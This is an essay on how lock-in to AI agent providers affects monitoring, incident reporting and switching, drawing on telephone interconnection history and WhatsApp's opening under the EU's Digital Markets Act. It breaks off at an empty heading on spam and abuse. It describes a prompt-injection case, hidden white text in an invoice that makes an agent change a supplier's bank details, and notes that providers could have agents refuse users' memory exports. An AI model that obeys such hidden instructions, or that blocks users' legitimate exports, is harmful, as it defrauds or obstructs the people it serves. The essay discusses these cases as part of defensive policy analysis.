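# Interoperability and Lock-in among AI Agents: Effects on Safety Oversight

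## How users become tied to an AI agent, and what safety oversight needs

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can read a mailbox, look up an order, fill in a form and send a payment. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent service. Businesses were the first to experiment with agents. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for the general public, according to Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026).

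As a user connects an agent to more accounts and lets it store more about how they work, the agent becomes more useful but also harder to leave. Economists use the term lock-in for when leaving a provider is so difficult or expensive that users stay even when they would prefer another. Lock-in is an old subject in competition policy, but with agents it also affects safety. An agent can do damage while acting for its user, and someone then has to notice, tell others and perhaps stop using it. There are serious arguments both that ties to a single provider make these steps easier and that they make them harder.

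### What an agent consists of

A plumbing-parts wholesaler with eight employees might use an AI agent to sort email, match incoming invoices against orders and prepare payments for the owner to approve. The agent has five parts: a model, a harness, tools, connections and a memory.

The model, the trained system that reads an invoice and produces the next step, is probably the easiest part to replace. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm is less locked in when it depends on AI infrastructure than when it depends on a finished application, because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the firm's own code stays portable. This applies best to firms that write their own software, but the wholesaler rents a finished agent.

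The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a working loop. The wholesaler might keep a rule there, such as "telephone the supplier before paying into a new bank account", as a skill. A skill is a file of instructions that the agent loads when a task matches. Skills look similar across vendors, but *Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026) documents how differently harnesses treat them. One limits the list of available skills to 2% of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and silently omits the rest. Another caps each request at 128 tools. So the wholesaler could copy every file intact to a new provider and still lose the bank-account rule, without any error message.

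Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as "search the inbox" or "create a payment". Connections are the logins and permissions that join those tools to the bank, the mail host and the accounting package. In *Position*, which argues for common standards, Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026) warn that switching costs rise sharply when each agent needs its own interfaces, data formats and login schemes. Two protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) are meant to reduce this work. MCP connects agents to tools and data, and A2A lets one agent hand tasks to another.

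Agent memory, the information about a user or task that an agent stores and reuses in later sessions, also ties users to an agent. The wholesaler's agent has learned that one supplier often bills twice by mistake, and that the owner wants a polite reminder sent after 30 days and a firm one after 60. Nobody wrote these things down. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how users who leave lose the tailored memory and have to teach their preferences again from scratch. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, call the process a "context flywheel", in which each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more use, and more use leaves more data with the provider. Leaving therefore becomes harder through ordinary use, without the firm deciding to invest in the agent.

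Staff habits add to lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that companies fit their processes, tests and skills to one model or agent framework. A company that switches has to change those as well.

Together, these make up the switching cost, which is the money and time spent, and the data and function lost, when a user changes provider. Two remedies are often proposed, portability and interoperability. Portability means that users can take their data, settings or identity to another provider in usable form, which for the wholesaler means the memory and the bank-account rule. Interoperability means that products from different companies can work together. Vertical interoperability gives outside products access to the platform beneath them, as when a rival's agent can use the wholesaler's mail system as fully as the mail company's own agent can. Horizontal interoperability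 connects rival services of the same kind, so that the wholesaler's agent could settle a disputed invoice with a supplier's agent from another provider.

### What switching costs do to a market

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, attributes switching costs to any investment a buyer makes specifically for the current seller and would have to repeat for a new one. Suppose an agent costs any provider $3,000 a year to supply, and changing provider would cost the wholesaler $1,000. In the second year, the current provider can charge up to $4,000 before the wholesaler gains by switching to a rival that charges $3,000. All the providers foresee that extra $1,000 and compete for it in the first year, which lowers the first-year price to $2,000. Klemperer calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff". In this simplest version it does no harm, because the wholesaler pays $6,000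 over two years, the same as without switching costs.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey many models and conclude that switching costs can raise or lower prices but seem more likely to raise them. Sellers concentrate on their existing customers and stop competing for each other's. A newcomer that needs other firms' customers to reach a workable size has a hard time, but one that wants only first-time buyers may find entry easier, since an incumbent focused on profiting from its old customers keeps its prices high. Companies also spend money on staying incompatible. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly changed its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit. Farrell and Klemperer cautiously favour policy that leans towards compatibility. Klemperer found little convincing empirical work on how switching costs affect profits, and only limited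 laboratory results, which pointed to higher profits.

These models mostly concern price, but their reasoning also applies to safety. In Klemperer's account, lock-in becomes a problem when contracts leave future prices *and qualities* open. One such quality is how carefully a provider tests the model that it will put into the wholesaler's agent next June. A provider can exploit locked-in customers by charging more or by testing less. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this formally for AI vendors and the organisations that deploy their systems. Monitoring gives a vendor reason to reduce risks only if the customer can act on the findings, and a higher switching cost makes it harder for the customer to act.

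### How tied users are now: the French opinion

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, gives the fullest official account of lock-in among agents in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The authority began studying the subject on its own initiative in January 2026 and heard from about forty respondents. Its opinion describes the sector and makes recommendations, but does not find that anyone broke the law.

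According to the authority, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. The figure comes from the data firm Sensor Tower, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* breaks it down as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) explains that its share counts unique users across mobile apps and the web. It is therefore weak evidence of who supplies agents that handle invoices inside companies. It also doesn't show that users are locked in. ChatGPT's share had been falling since September 2025, and EMARKETER reports that consumers do switch between assistants.

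The Autorité de la concurrence takes a similarly mixed view. It found that people and companies often use several agents side by side, which limits lock-in. It also saw no direct network effects, meaning that users gain no immediate benefit when someone else joins the same service, unlike on a social network. But people who use two agents for different jobs may not be able to replace one with the other. A company that switches faces a temporary drop in productivity, retraining and reconnecting its tools. An individual loses past conversations and the project spaces that hold their working rules. Respondents also cited security approvals, data-governance requirements and multi-year contracts as obstacles. The authority concluded that stored user histories make switching costly and difficult and could lock users in, but it did not estimate the cost.

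It asked companies to let users change agents without losing significant information or function, and asked vertically integrated firms to open their services to outside agents. It also recommended open and collaborative governance for the standards behind agent-based shopping, with as much openness as security and reliability allow, though how much they allow is largely unsettled.

Much of the concern about concentration is about the products linked to an agent. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products linked to each company's assistant. He argues that users' ability to leave easily restrains abuse, but that this check disappears if one or a few firms dominate and people become locked in. By contrast, the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, argues in its regulatory comments that integration may improve quality and reduce transaction costs.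 For example, an agent that comes with the wholesaler's mail system saves the firm an afternoon of setting up permissions.

It seems that agents can remove the hassle of switching providers, but they can do less about a three-year contract or a provider that refuses to release data. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes most lock-in to hassle, such as moving old data, updating recurring payments and reconfiguring settings. On this view, lock-in will fade because agents can do that work themselves, running the old and new systems in parallel until the new one is stable, which brings the effort of switching close to zero. However, the French authority noted that providers could block exports of memory by instructing their agents to refuse them.

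### When a user leaves on safety grounds

Suppose the wholesaler comes to think that provider A's agent is more dangerous than provider B's. Let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be the yearly chance of serious harm that the firm perceives with each, *H* the loss if it happens and *S* the switching cost. Looking one year ahead, the firm switches when

(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) × *H* > *S*

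Suppose the firm puts the chance of a large fraudulent payment at 2% a year with A and 0.5% with B, and the loss at $100,000. Moving to B is then worth 1.5% of $100,000, or $1,500. The firm will move if switching costs $1,000, but if it costs $5,000 the firm will stay with A, even though it believes A is four times as risky. At $5,000, the gap in risk would have to exceed five percentage points for the firm to move, compared with one point at $1,000.

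The one-year horizon matters because the firm pays *S* once but gains the $1,500 every year. Over four years the gain is $6,000, enough to justify even the expensive move. But providers replace their models every few months, so the firm can't count on today's gap lasting four years. Moving also carries some risk, because the new agent does not yet know which supplier bills twice.

The condition has two larger faults. One is that users cannot observe *r*. If the true risk is 2% a year with provider A and 0.5% with provider B, about 90% of A's customers and 98% of B's would get through five years without an incident, so a single firm can hardly tell the two apart from its own experience. It has to rely on reputation, marketing and the occasional news story. Anyone who had the incident counts for 1,000 customers of each provider could easily see the difference, since one would expect around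 20 incidents a year for A and 5 for B.

The other fault is that *H* covers only the firm's own loss. An agent that leaks customers' bank details hurts the customers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them. The same applies to a company choosing an agent. If the wholesaler's customers stood to lose a further $400,000, the full expected gain from moving would be 1.5% of $500,000, or $7,500. That exceeds the $5,000 switching cost, so moving would be better overall. The firm stays because its own expected gain is only $1,500. Cutting the switching cost to $2,000 would bring it closer to the firm's gain, but the wholesaler still would not move.

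### Monitoring, reporting and leaving

Besides letting users leave an agent, safety oversight requires monitoring what agents do and reporting incidents. Each of these three needs different information, which is held in different places.

| Function | Who has to act | What they need to know | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider, the user, and connected services such as a bank | The trace (the record of the agent's steps, including tool calls, inputs and outputs) and what the user wanted done | The provider has most of the trace; the bank and mail host have their own logs; the user knows the intention |
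| Incident reporting | Whoever notices first, who then has to reach the provider, other users, the people harmed and any regulator | What happened, which model version and permissions were involved, who lost what, whether it can happen again | The provider and the user each have a part; victims often see only the result |
| Switching away | The user | How often each provider's agents cause harm, whether the alternative runs on the same model, what the move would destroy | Providers know their own incidents; usually nobody outside can compare them |

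Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details. The owner sees a normal invoice and approves it, and the bank sees an authorised payment to a new account. Only the trace shows that the agent changed the supplier's record straight after opening the attachment. Someone would need the traces of many firms to see the same thing happening at forty of them in one morning.

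If the wholesaler then decides to leave, it needs to know which model the new product uses. The French authority notes that Anthropic's models also run inside other companies' products, including Perplexity's agent and the coding tool Cursor. The wholesaler may therefore change providers and still have the same model, possibly with the same weakness.

### Does lock-in help or hinder?

The case for lock-in starts from the example of the forty firms. When one company supplies the model, harness, memory and connections, it holds the whole trace, can spot the pattern and can push a fix to every customer within hours, and everyone knows it is responsible. If the same agent is split among four companies, each holds only a fragment of the trace and can blame the other three. Openness also creates new places to attack. Sharma and colleagues, who favour interoperability, concede that translation layers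 between incompatible systems expand the attack surface, as bridges between blockchains did. A respondent to the French consultation said that delegating permissions among agents is far from solved, and is a serious problem for mail systems and databases. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), which models platforms that host other companies' agents, counts leakage and governance among the problems of portability and examines what a platform must verify before an agent's record moves elsewhere.

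However, the provider may be the only one that sees everything, so if it misses a pattern or keeps quiet about one, no outsider will know. Sharma and colleagues argue that shared standards allow systematic auditing and community-wide threat modelling, which are difficult when every vendor has its own format. Users who cannot leave also lose their main way of putting pressure on a provider. Moure and colleagues list weaker safety guardrails, higher prices and less privacy among the likely results once a provider has locked in its users. If a very large provider fails to catch a fault, it reaches all of that provider's customers at once, and they cannot leave quickly.

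Both hypotheses could hold for the same provider, which might be very good at stopping fraud against its customers and very bad at admitting its own mistakes. The argument for lock-in is mostly about how quickly a provider can see problems and act on them, while the argument against it is mostly about outside scrutiny and incentives. In principle, the two effects could be separated by leaving one provider in charge of the whole agent while requiring it to share incident data and release memory on request.

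Easier switching might also do harm by reducing the money available for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Customers who can switch quickly make that loss faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews formal models of such races, beginning with a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. But these models describe developers racing to build something, and that race would continue even if customers could not switch. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) comes closer to the case of agents by modelling a provider whose spending on safety benefits all the firms that build on its product. In this model, stronger competition among those firms leads them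 to compete on safety, but it also cuts the profits that fund it, and total investment in safety may fall.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what buyers can see. If the wholesaler can quickly compare prices but cannot compare harm rates, cheap switching rewards the cheaper agent. It may even penalize a provider for publishing its incidents, because this raises customers' estimate of *r*<sub>A</sub> while their estimate of a silent rival's *r*<sub>B</sub> stays low. With a switching cost of $1,000, the provider loses the wholesaler if the perceived gap is just over one percentage point. At $5,000, the same gap would not lose it the account, but a careless provider would keep its account too. If every provider had to report incidents in comparable form, silence would no longer be an advantage, and cheap switching could then reward the provider with fewer incidents.

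## The telephone network: outside equipment, portable numbers and traceable calls

For most of the twentieth century one company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), ran most of the US telephone network, made the telephones and decided what customers could attach to the lines. It defended this control largely on safety grounds, with an argument much like the one for letting a single provider run an agent's model, harness and connections. From 1968 onwards, regulators and courts removed that control. Customers gained the right to use other companies' equipment, and later to keep their number when they changed carrier, while new carriers joined the network. Outside equipment was subject to safety tests and seems to have done little damage, but the new carriers joined without a reliable way to check who was really calling, and regulators are still trying to add one.

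### Outside equipment

Until 1968, AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned customers from connecting any device "not furnished by the telephone company". The test case was the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. An operator at a radio base station placed the telephone handset in the device's cradle, and a circuit turned on the radio transmitter whenever the caller on the telephone spoke. Thomas Carter's company made about 4,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The telephone companies warned customers that they would be penalized for using one. Under the tariff, the penalties could include loss of service.

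According to the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), AT&T argued in its defence that the telephone companies needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part of the system because they were responsible for the whole. AT&T said outside equipment would divide the responsibility for making the parts work, and would slow improvements because outside manufacturers would resist changes that made their products obsolete.

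The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but saw no reason to end the general ban, because he feared serious harm to the network. The commissioners struck down the whole ban, objecting that it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, while AT&T allowed its own connecting equipment. Telephone companies could still block a device that caused actual harm, and they could set reasonable technical standards. If they later improved the network, they could revise the standards, and owners of devices that no longer met them would have to rebuild the devices or stop using them.

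This moved the burden of proof to AT&T. According to the historian Peter Temin, Bernard Strassburg of the FCC required AT&T to explain exactly how a device would damage the network before the agency would prohibit it.

AT&T responded with new tariffs, in force from January 1969. Customers could now attach outside equipment, but only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied, and only with the company's own unit for dialling and other control signals. The FCC let the tariffs take effect despite objections that they assumed harm in advance, an assumption the FCC had just found unreasonable in its Carterfone decision.

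Anyone who bought a rival's telephone then also had to rent a protective device. A dissenting judge in the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) found it difficult to see why a customer would do that. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of protective device, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. The jury in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) found that AT&T had illegally monopolised the equipment market, mainly through its opposition to certification and the tariffs that required these devices.

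Even so, the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network, through hazardous voltages, excessively strong signals and faulty control signalling, among other things. It also found that engineers could specify these harms clearly enough for anyone with normal technical skills to understand and act on them. Either AT&T's protective devices or a programme of standards and enforced certification would therefore protect the network. The finding that certification would suffice is more credible because the report's panel included executives from AT&T and Bell Telephone Laboratories.

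The FCC chose certification, and in 1975 it issued the rules known as Part 68. A manufacturer registered a model by showing that it met the technical limits, and any customer could then plug that model straight into the network. Unregistered equipment still needed a protective device. The carriers' own equipment had to be registered too, although the FCC exempted almost everything already in use. Bell companies put their first-year costs at $94 million, while the FCC called the programme's costs minimal. The Fourth Circuit upheld the rules in 1977.

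The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists the four harms that the tests covered:

- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to telephone company equipment
- malfunction of billing equipment
- worse service for people other than the user and the person at the other end of the call

In the 1970s few people outside the telephone companies understood how equipment and the network affected each other, so the FCC based the first tests largely on the carriers' internal standards. By 2000 there were independent laboratories and standards bodies, and the FCC then stopped approving equipment altogether (Federal Register, *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment*, 2001).

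| Period | Who set the technical conditions | Who approved outside equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | AT&T, which banned it | Nobody |
| 1969 to 1977 | AT&T, through its protective devices | No approval, but each connection needed AT&T's device |
| From 1977 | The FCC, borrowing from the carriers' standards | The FCC, model by model |
| From 2001 | Industry bodies, with the FCC as the last resort in disputes | Private certifiers or the manufacturers themselves |

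Little evidence exists on how much harm outside equipment did. In 1973 state regulators, who feared that outside equipment would push up local telephone rates, studied 1,523 cases of trouble and concluded that it had worsened service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. But this comparison predates Part 68, and outside equipment still generally sat behind protective devices then, so the data can't show what direct connection would have done.

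A 1974 dispute is a more concrete warning. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a protective device. The FCC assumed that four batteries could not hurt a telephone network, but *History of Computer Communications* recounts that the machine had a design fault and could cause harm in some circumstances. In a quiet settlement, AT&T supplied protective circuitry and Phonemate built it into every machine.

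Later evidence is indirect. When the FCC asked in 1999 whether it could drop the tests, carriers, manufacturers and trade associations agreed that badly designed equipment could still harm the network and that all four protections should stay. A Texas consumer advocate pointed out that manufacturers have too little reason to prevent damage to the network, because all its users share the cost. These people had lived with direct connection for two decades and wanted to keep it, with tests, which is reassuring but doesn't show how much damage had occurred.

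### Portable numbers

Customers could now choose their own telephone, but their number still tied them to a carrier. In the US from 1986, for example, a local telephone company that received a call to a toll-free 800 number read the next three digits and passed the call to the long-distance carrier that held that block of numbers. A firm that changed carrier therefore had to change its number, along with its stationery and advertisements. From 1 May 1993, the local company instead looked up the whole number in a database and sent the call to the carrier listed there, so only the database entry had to change when a firm switched carrier.

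In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (2007), Viard measured how number portability affected prices. FCC rules made carriers charge old and new customers the same price, so they couldn't follow Klemperer's bargain-then-ripoff pattern of low prices for newcomers and high prices later. A carrier with many locked-in customers has a reason to charge everyone more, but it also has a reason to charge everyone less, to attract new customers who will then be locked in. Portability weakens both motives, so its effect on prices was hard to predict.

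Viard examined 219 AT&T contracts with large businesses, filed between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free service, and the rest, which covered only services that had always been portable, served as a control group. On the contracts with toll-free service, prices fell 3.4% between the FCC's decision in August 1991 and the start of portability, and another 4.4% afterwards. Prices in the control group did not change significantly. Since toll-free service made up 31% of the average contract, the 4.4% fall implies a fall of about 14% for toll-free service. Prices for toll-free service that AT&T and MCI sold separately fell by a similar amount. This is fairly strong evidence that lock-in had kept prices up, even in a market that was growing quickly. Viard adds that the technology for portability was available in 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed the lower prices by six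 years.

There were no comprehensive data on which toll-free customers switched. The evidence for mobile phones is better because US carriers all introduced portability at the same time, in November 2003. A central database let the old and new carriers coordinate each move, usually within two or three hours. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (2025), tracked advertised plans in 26 metropolitan areas from January 2003 to June 2004 and combined them with household surveys and ratings of call quality. They estimated that prices fell 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. Excluding the months at either end of the period lowers the estimate to 2.1%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Park, in *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (2011), found that the price drop also varied by plan, from about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes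 to 6.8% for plans with the most.

The movement of customers matters more for safety. AT&T's mobile service had the lowest quality rating in the data and Verizon's had the highest. The two cut their prices by almost the same percentage, but AT&T lost 4.2 percentage points of market share, around a fifth of its total, while Verizon gained 1.3 points. Chen and colleagues infer that people had been putting up with poor service to keep their numbers. Portability reached every carrier at once, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison, and other problems at AT&T may explain part of its loss. But if the inference is right, lock-in had been protecting a weak product, as the case against lock-in predicts.

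Mobile customers could judge quality for themselves because they noticed dropped calls. The wholesaler can't judge an agent's safety that way, because serious incidents are too rare for one firm to compare agents from its own experience. If switching agents became as easy as switching mobile carriers, the wholesaler would probably switch for a lower price or a faster agent, but it would switch for a safer one only if someone published how the agents differed in safety.

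A telephone number is also unusually easy to transfer, because it is ten digits long and means the same thing to every carrier. A new provider's agent, by contrast, may not be able to use what the old one learned, such as which supplier bills twice. Easy transfer also carries a risk, because a criminal who persuades a carrier to move someone else's number receives that person's calls and text messages, including login codes. A criminal who stole an agent's memory would learn far more about its user than those calls and messages reveal.

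### Traceable calls

Toll-free portability depended on Signalling System 7 (SS7), a set of messages that telephone networks exchange to set up calls. SS7 can also carry the caller's number. Its designers assumed a fairly small group of carriers that trusted one another, so each network generally accepted the number passed on by the previous one. Internet calling then brought in many small providers, some of which let customers enter any caller number they liked, so a fraudster abroad could appear to be calling from the victim's town or bank.

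This is caller-ID spoofing, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) puts the resulting losses in the billions of dollars. Carriers can't block every call whose displayed number differs from the real one, because some differences are legitimate. For example, a business may want all its outgoing calls to show its main number.

The US remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures for calls. The FCC has enforced it since June 2021, according to *Robocalls* (2026). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes the system as it now stands. In outline, it works like this:

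1. A carrier obtains a token that shows it may take part, and uses the token to get a digital certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. A governance body sets the conditions for granting and revoking both.
2. When a customer makes a call, the carrier that puts the call onto the network gives it a grade, called an attestation. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C means that it can vouch for neither, as with many calls arriving from abroad.
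3. The carrier signs a short record containing the number, the grade and its own name, and sends the record along with the call.
4. The receiving carrier checks the signature with the signer's public key. It can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

A valid signature shows which carrier vouched for the number, but the caller may still be a fraudster.

An industry group overseen by the FCC uses traceback to find the source of a suspicious call after it has been made. The group gives the receiving carrier the time of the call, the number called and the number displayed, and asks which company passed it the call. The carrier checks its records and names the company, and the group then asks that company the same question. This continues until the group reaches the carrier whose customer made the call. A signature can shorten the search by identifying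 the carrier that signed the call.

In this way, rival companies that each know only their own part of a call's route can together reconstruct all of it. Defenders of lock-in worry that records will be fragmented like this when several companies supply the parts of an agent. Telephone carriers have shown that such records can be pieced together, provided that everyone keeps them and answers questions. Each carrier must also file a plan against illegal robocalls in an FCC database, and other carriers may accept calls only from companies listed there, so a carrier removed for breaking the rules can no longer pass its calls to them.

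Call signing has spread slowly. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reported that carriers signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet calls, but that only 15–24% of calls reached the receiving network with a valid signature. By August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share yet in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures come from hundreds of providers that use its products, so they may not represent the whole network. Rates are higher among the largest carriers. Another vendor, TNS (2025), found that 84% of the traffic between seven leading US providers in the first half of 2025 was signed and verified.

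Many calls lose their signatures because they cross an older network, even when the networks at both ends are modern. The signing system works only on internet-based networks. The FCC required operators of older networks to upgrade or to work on an alternative, but as of 2023 it had not specified what the alternative should be. One proposal is to send the signed record separately, bypassing the old equipment. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* proposes replacing signatures with a challenge-and-response check that works on both old and new networks.

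Full coverage wouldn't solve the problem, because a carrier grades its own paying customers' calls. In TransNexus's August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C, so the grades are somewhat informative. But the ten providers with the highest proportions of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A. TNS reported in 2026 that confidence in the A grade was falling. One reason is fraud with SIM boxes, machines full of mobile SIM cards that make calls from elsewhere look like ordinary local ones.

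*Robocalls* notes that signing has so far failed to reduce the volume of robocalls. TransNexus counted 3.2% of calls as robocalls in August 2026. That figure does not measure illegal calls, because the FCC defines a robocall as any call that uses an autodialler or a recorded or artificial voice, which includes lawful calls such as a school's announcement that it is closed.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers run stricter checks on the companies that send them traffic. It also proposed tougher conditions for each grade and fewer exemptions from signing. It acknowledged that all its measures depend on the carriers, which must respond to traceback requests and check their customers meaningfully. Fraudsters look for the carrier with the weakest controls.

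I think this history gives some support to the case for lock-in, because a monopoly that owned every line could have traced calls far more easily.

The order of events also mattered. Outside equipment had to pass tests before it could connect directly, but carriers had joined the network years before call signing started. More than five years after the FCC began enforcing call signing, little more than half of calls arrive signed.

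### What carries over to agents

The Carterfone rule transfers well to agents. If the wholesaler's mail company refuses access to a rival's agent on security grounds, a regulator can ask, as Strassburg asked AT&T, what exactly would go wrong and whether the company's own agent passes the same test. The next risk is that the company, like AT&T with its protective devices, admits rival agents but routes them through a security layer that it designs and charges for. That layer might stop real attacks and still make every rival slower and more expensive.

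Testing transfers less well to AI agents. A telephone connects to the network at a socket, where an engineer can measure voltage and signal strength against fixed limits, and one unit of a model behaves much like the next. An agent's next step depends on its model, its memory and whatever it has just read, so two firms using the same version can see different behaviour. The provider may also replace the model a month later. Testing whether an agent stays within its permissions, keeps a log and stops on command is closer to testing a telephone. A certification scheme for AI assistants, an issue in the EU's Android order, could check those things much more easily than the agent's judgement.

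Part 68 also addressed a much easier problem than it might seem, because its fourth harm excluded harm to either party to the call. A telephone that met every limit could still carry a fraudulent conversation. Most of the damage an agent can do is of this kind. When the wholesaler's agent pays a fraudster, its connection to the bank works perfectly. The record of outside equipment is therefore weak evidence that testing agents would make open access safe, and robocalls are probably the closer comparison.

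Signatures would help with agents, but mostly after a loss. Suppose agent protocols handled identity in a way that let every payment request carry a signed statement of which provider's agent sent it and for which customer. The bank would still have accepted the payment prompted by the white text in the invoice, because the agent was genuine and the owner had approved it, which would have earned it an A in the telephone system. But if forty firms lost money in one morning through several banks, the banks could compare signatures and see that one provider's agents had sent all the payments.

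Finding the cause would take something like traceback, with the bank, the provider and the mail host each required to hand over its part of the record. This would be more intrusive than tracing a telephone call, which a carrier can do from numbers and times without knowing what anyone said. To find the hidden instruction, investigators would have to open the wholesaler's mail and see what the agent had read.

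## WhatsApp: opening a messaging service to other apps and to rival AI assistants

An investigator who needs to see what an agent read in an email account can ask the email provider to open the mailbox. This is harder on WhatsApp because the service uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys needed to read its messages. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, delivers personal messages but cannot read them.

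EU regulators have required Meta to open WhatsApp in two ways. Since March 2024, other messaging apps have had the right to exchange messages with it (horizontal interoperability). In June 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto the service (vertical interoperability). Connecting other apps leaves the encryption largely intact but divides responsibility for abuse between two companies. An outside assistant can read everything users send it, so someone has to monitor how it behaves.

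### How a message crosses to another app

The right to connect comes from Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets duties for the largest digital platforms. Article 7 applies to gatekeepers, companies the Commission has designated as controlling an important route to users. In messaging, the Commission has designated only Meta, for WhatsApp and Messenger. It left out Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email already runs on open standards.

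Under the rules in the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, any messaging provider that operates in the EU, or plans to, can ask Meta for a connection. Meta must grant reasonable requests within three months, free of charge. For WhatsApp, the duty covered messages and files between two people from March 2024 and group chats from September 2025, and it will cover voice and video calls from September 2027. Article 7 also requires Meta to preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption.

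Suppose Ben uses an outside app called BirdyChat and wants to write to Anna, who uses WhatsApp. In the design that Meta published in 2024, the message travels like this:

1. Ben's app obtains Anna's public key, a code that can lock a message for Anna but can't unlock it.
2. Ben's phone encrypts the message. Meta prefers outside apps to use the Signal protocol, the encryption method that WhatsApp itself uses, and accepts another method only if the provider shows that it is equally secure.
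3. Ben's app connects to WhatsApp's servers, presents proof from BirdyChat of who Ben is, and hands over the encrypted message.
4. WhatsApp passes the message to Anna's phone, which unlocks it with a private key that never leaves the phone.

Neither company can read the message in transit. But Ben's app has to decrypt Anna's replies to display them, and it could then copy them elsewhere. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) promises to maintain encryption and other privacy guarantees only "as far as possible", and Meta has said it can't guarantee what another provider does with messages.

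BirdyChat and Haiket became the first two apps to connect to WhatsApp in November 2025, twenty months after the first deadline. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), BirdyChat builds messaging into a set of productivity tools, and Haiket transcribes speech as people talk. These features may well be safe, but they work on decrypted content, so Anna has to trust a company she didn't choose.

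The Commission's document gives no figure for how many people use the link and says it is too soon to judge the effect. Several other providers have expressed interest but have not connected. The number of users is probably small, since WhatsApp turns outside chats off by default. *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing*, a review for the retailer Galaxus, reports that a WhatsApp user must turn on outside apps and then BirdyChat specifically before someone on BirdyChat can reach them. The reviewer also tried to download Haiket but could only join a waiting list.

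### What security researchers objected to

Jenny Blessing and Ross Anderson, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued in *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) that besides exchanging encrypted messages, the companies would have to confirm users' identities, manage keys, decide what data to share and moderate content across two services.

For example, Anna's phone relies on BirdyChat to supply Ben's public key. Someone who broke into BirdyChat's servers could substitute their own key, read Anna's messages and forward them to Ben, perhaps without either of them noticing. Anna and Ben can guard against this by comparing security codes, though few people do. The same weakness exists within a single service, where everyone relies on one company for keys, but connecting two services adds a second company that can fail.

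Another objection concerns metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when, which message encryption does not hide. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said connecting to WhatsApp would lower Signal's privacy standards. Signal can decline, because Article 7 binds only the gatekeeper. This protects Signal's users, but it also means the law does little for people who want to leave WhatsApp for Signal and keep writing to friends who stay on WhatsApp.

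Defenders of interoperability answered the most serious fear, that a server between two apps would have to decrypt and re-encrypt every message. The Matrix.org Foundation, which maintains an open messaging standard, argued that outside apps could adopt the gatekeeper's encryption or translate between the two systems on the user's phone. Meta's design largely follows the first approach. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Launching Third-Party Chat Support Across EU Countries* (2025) reports that partner apps must match WhatsApp's level of encryption. The defenders therefore have a fairly good answer on encryption, but a weaker one on abuse.

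### Spam, blocking and abuse reports

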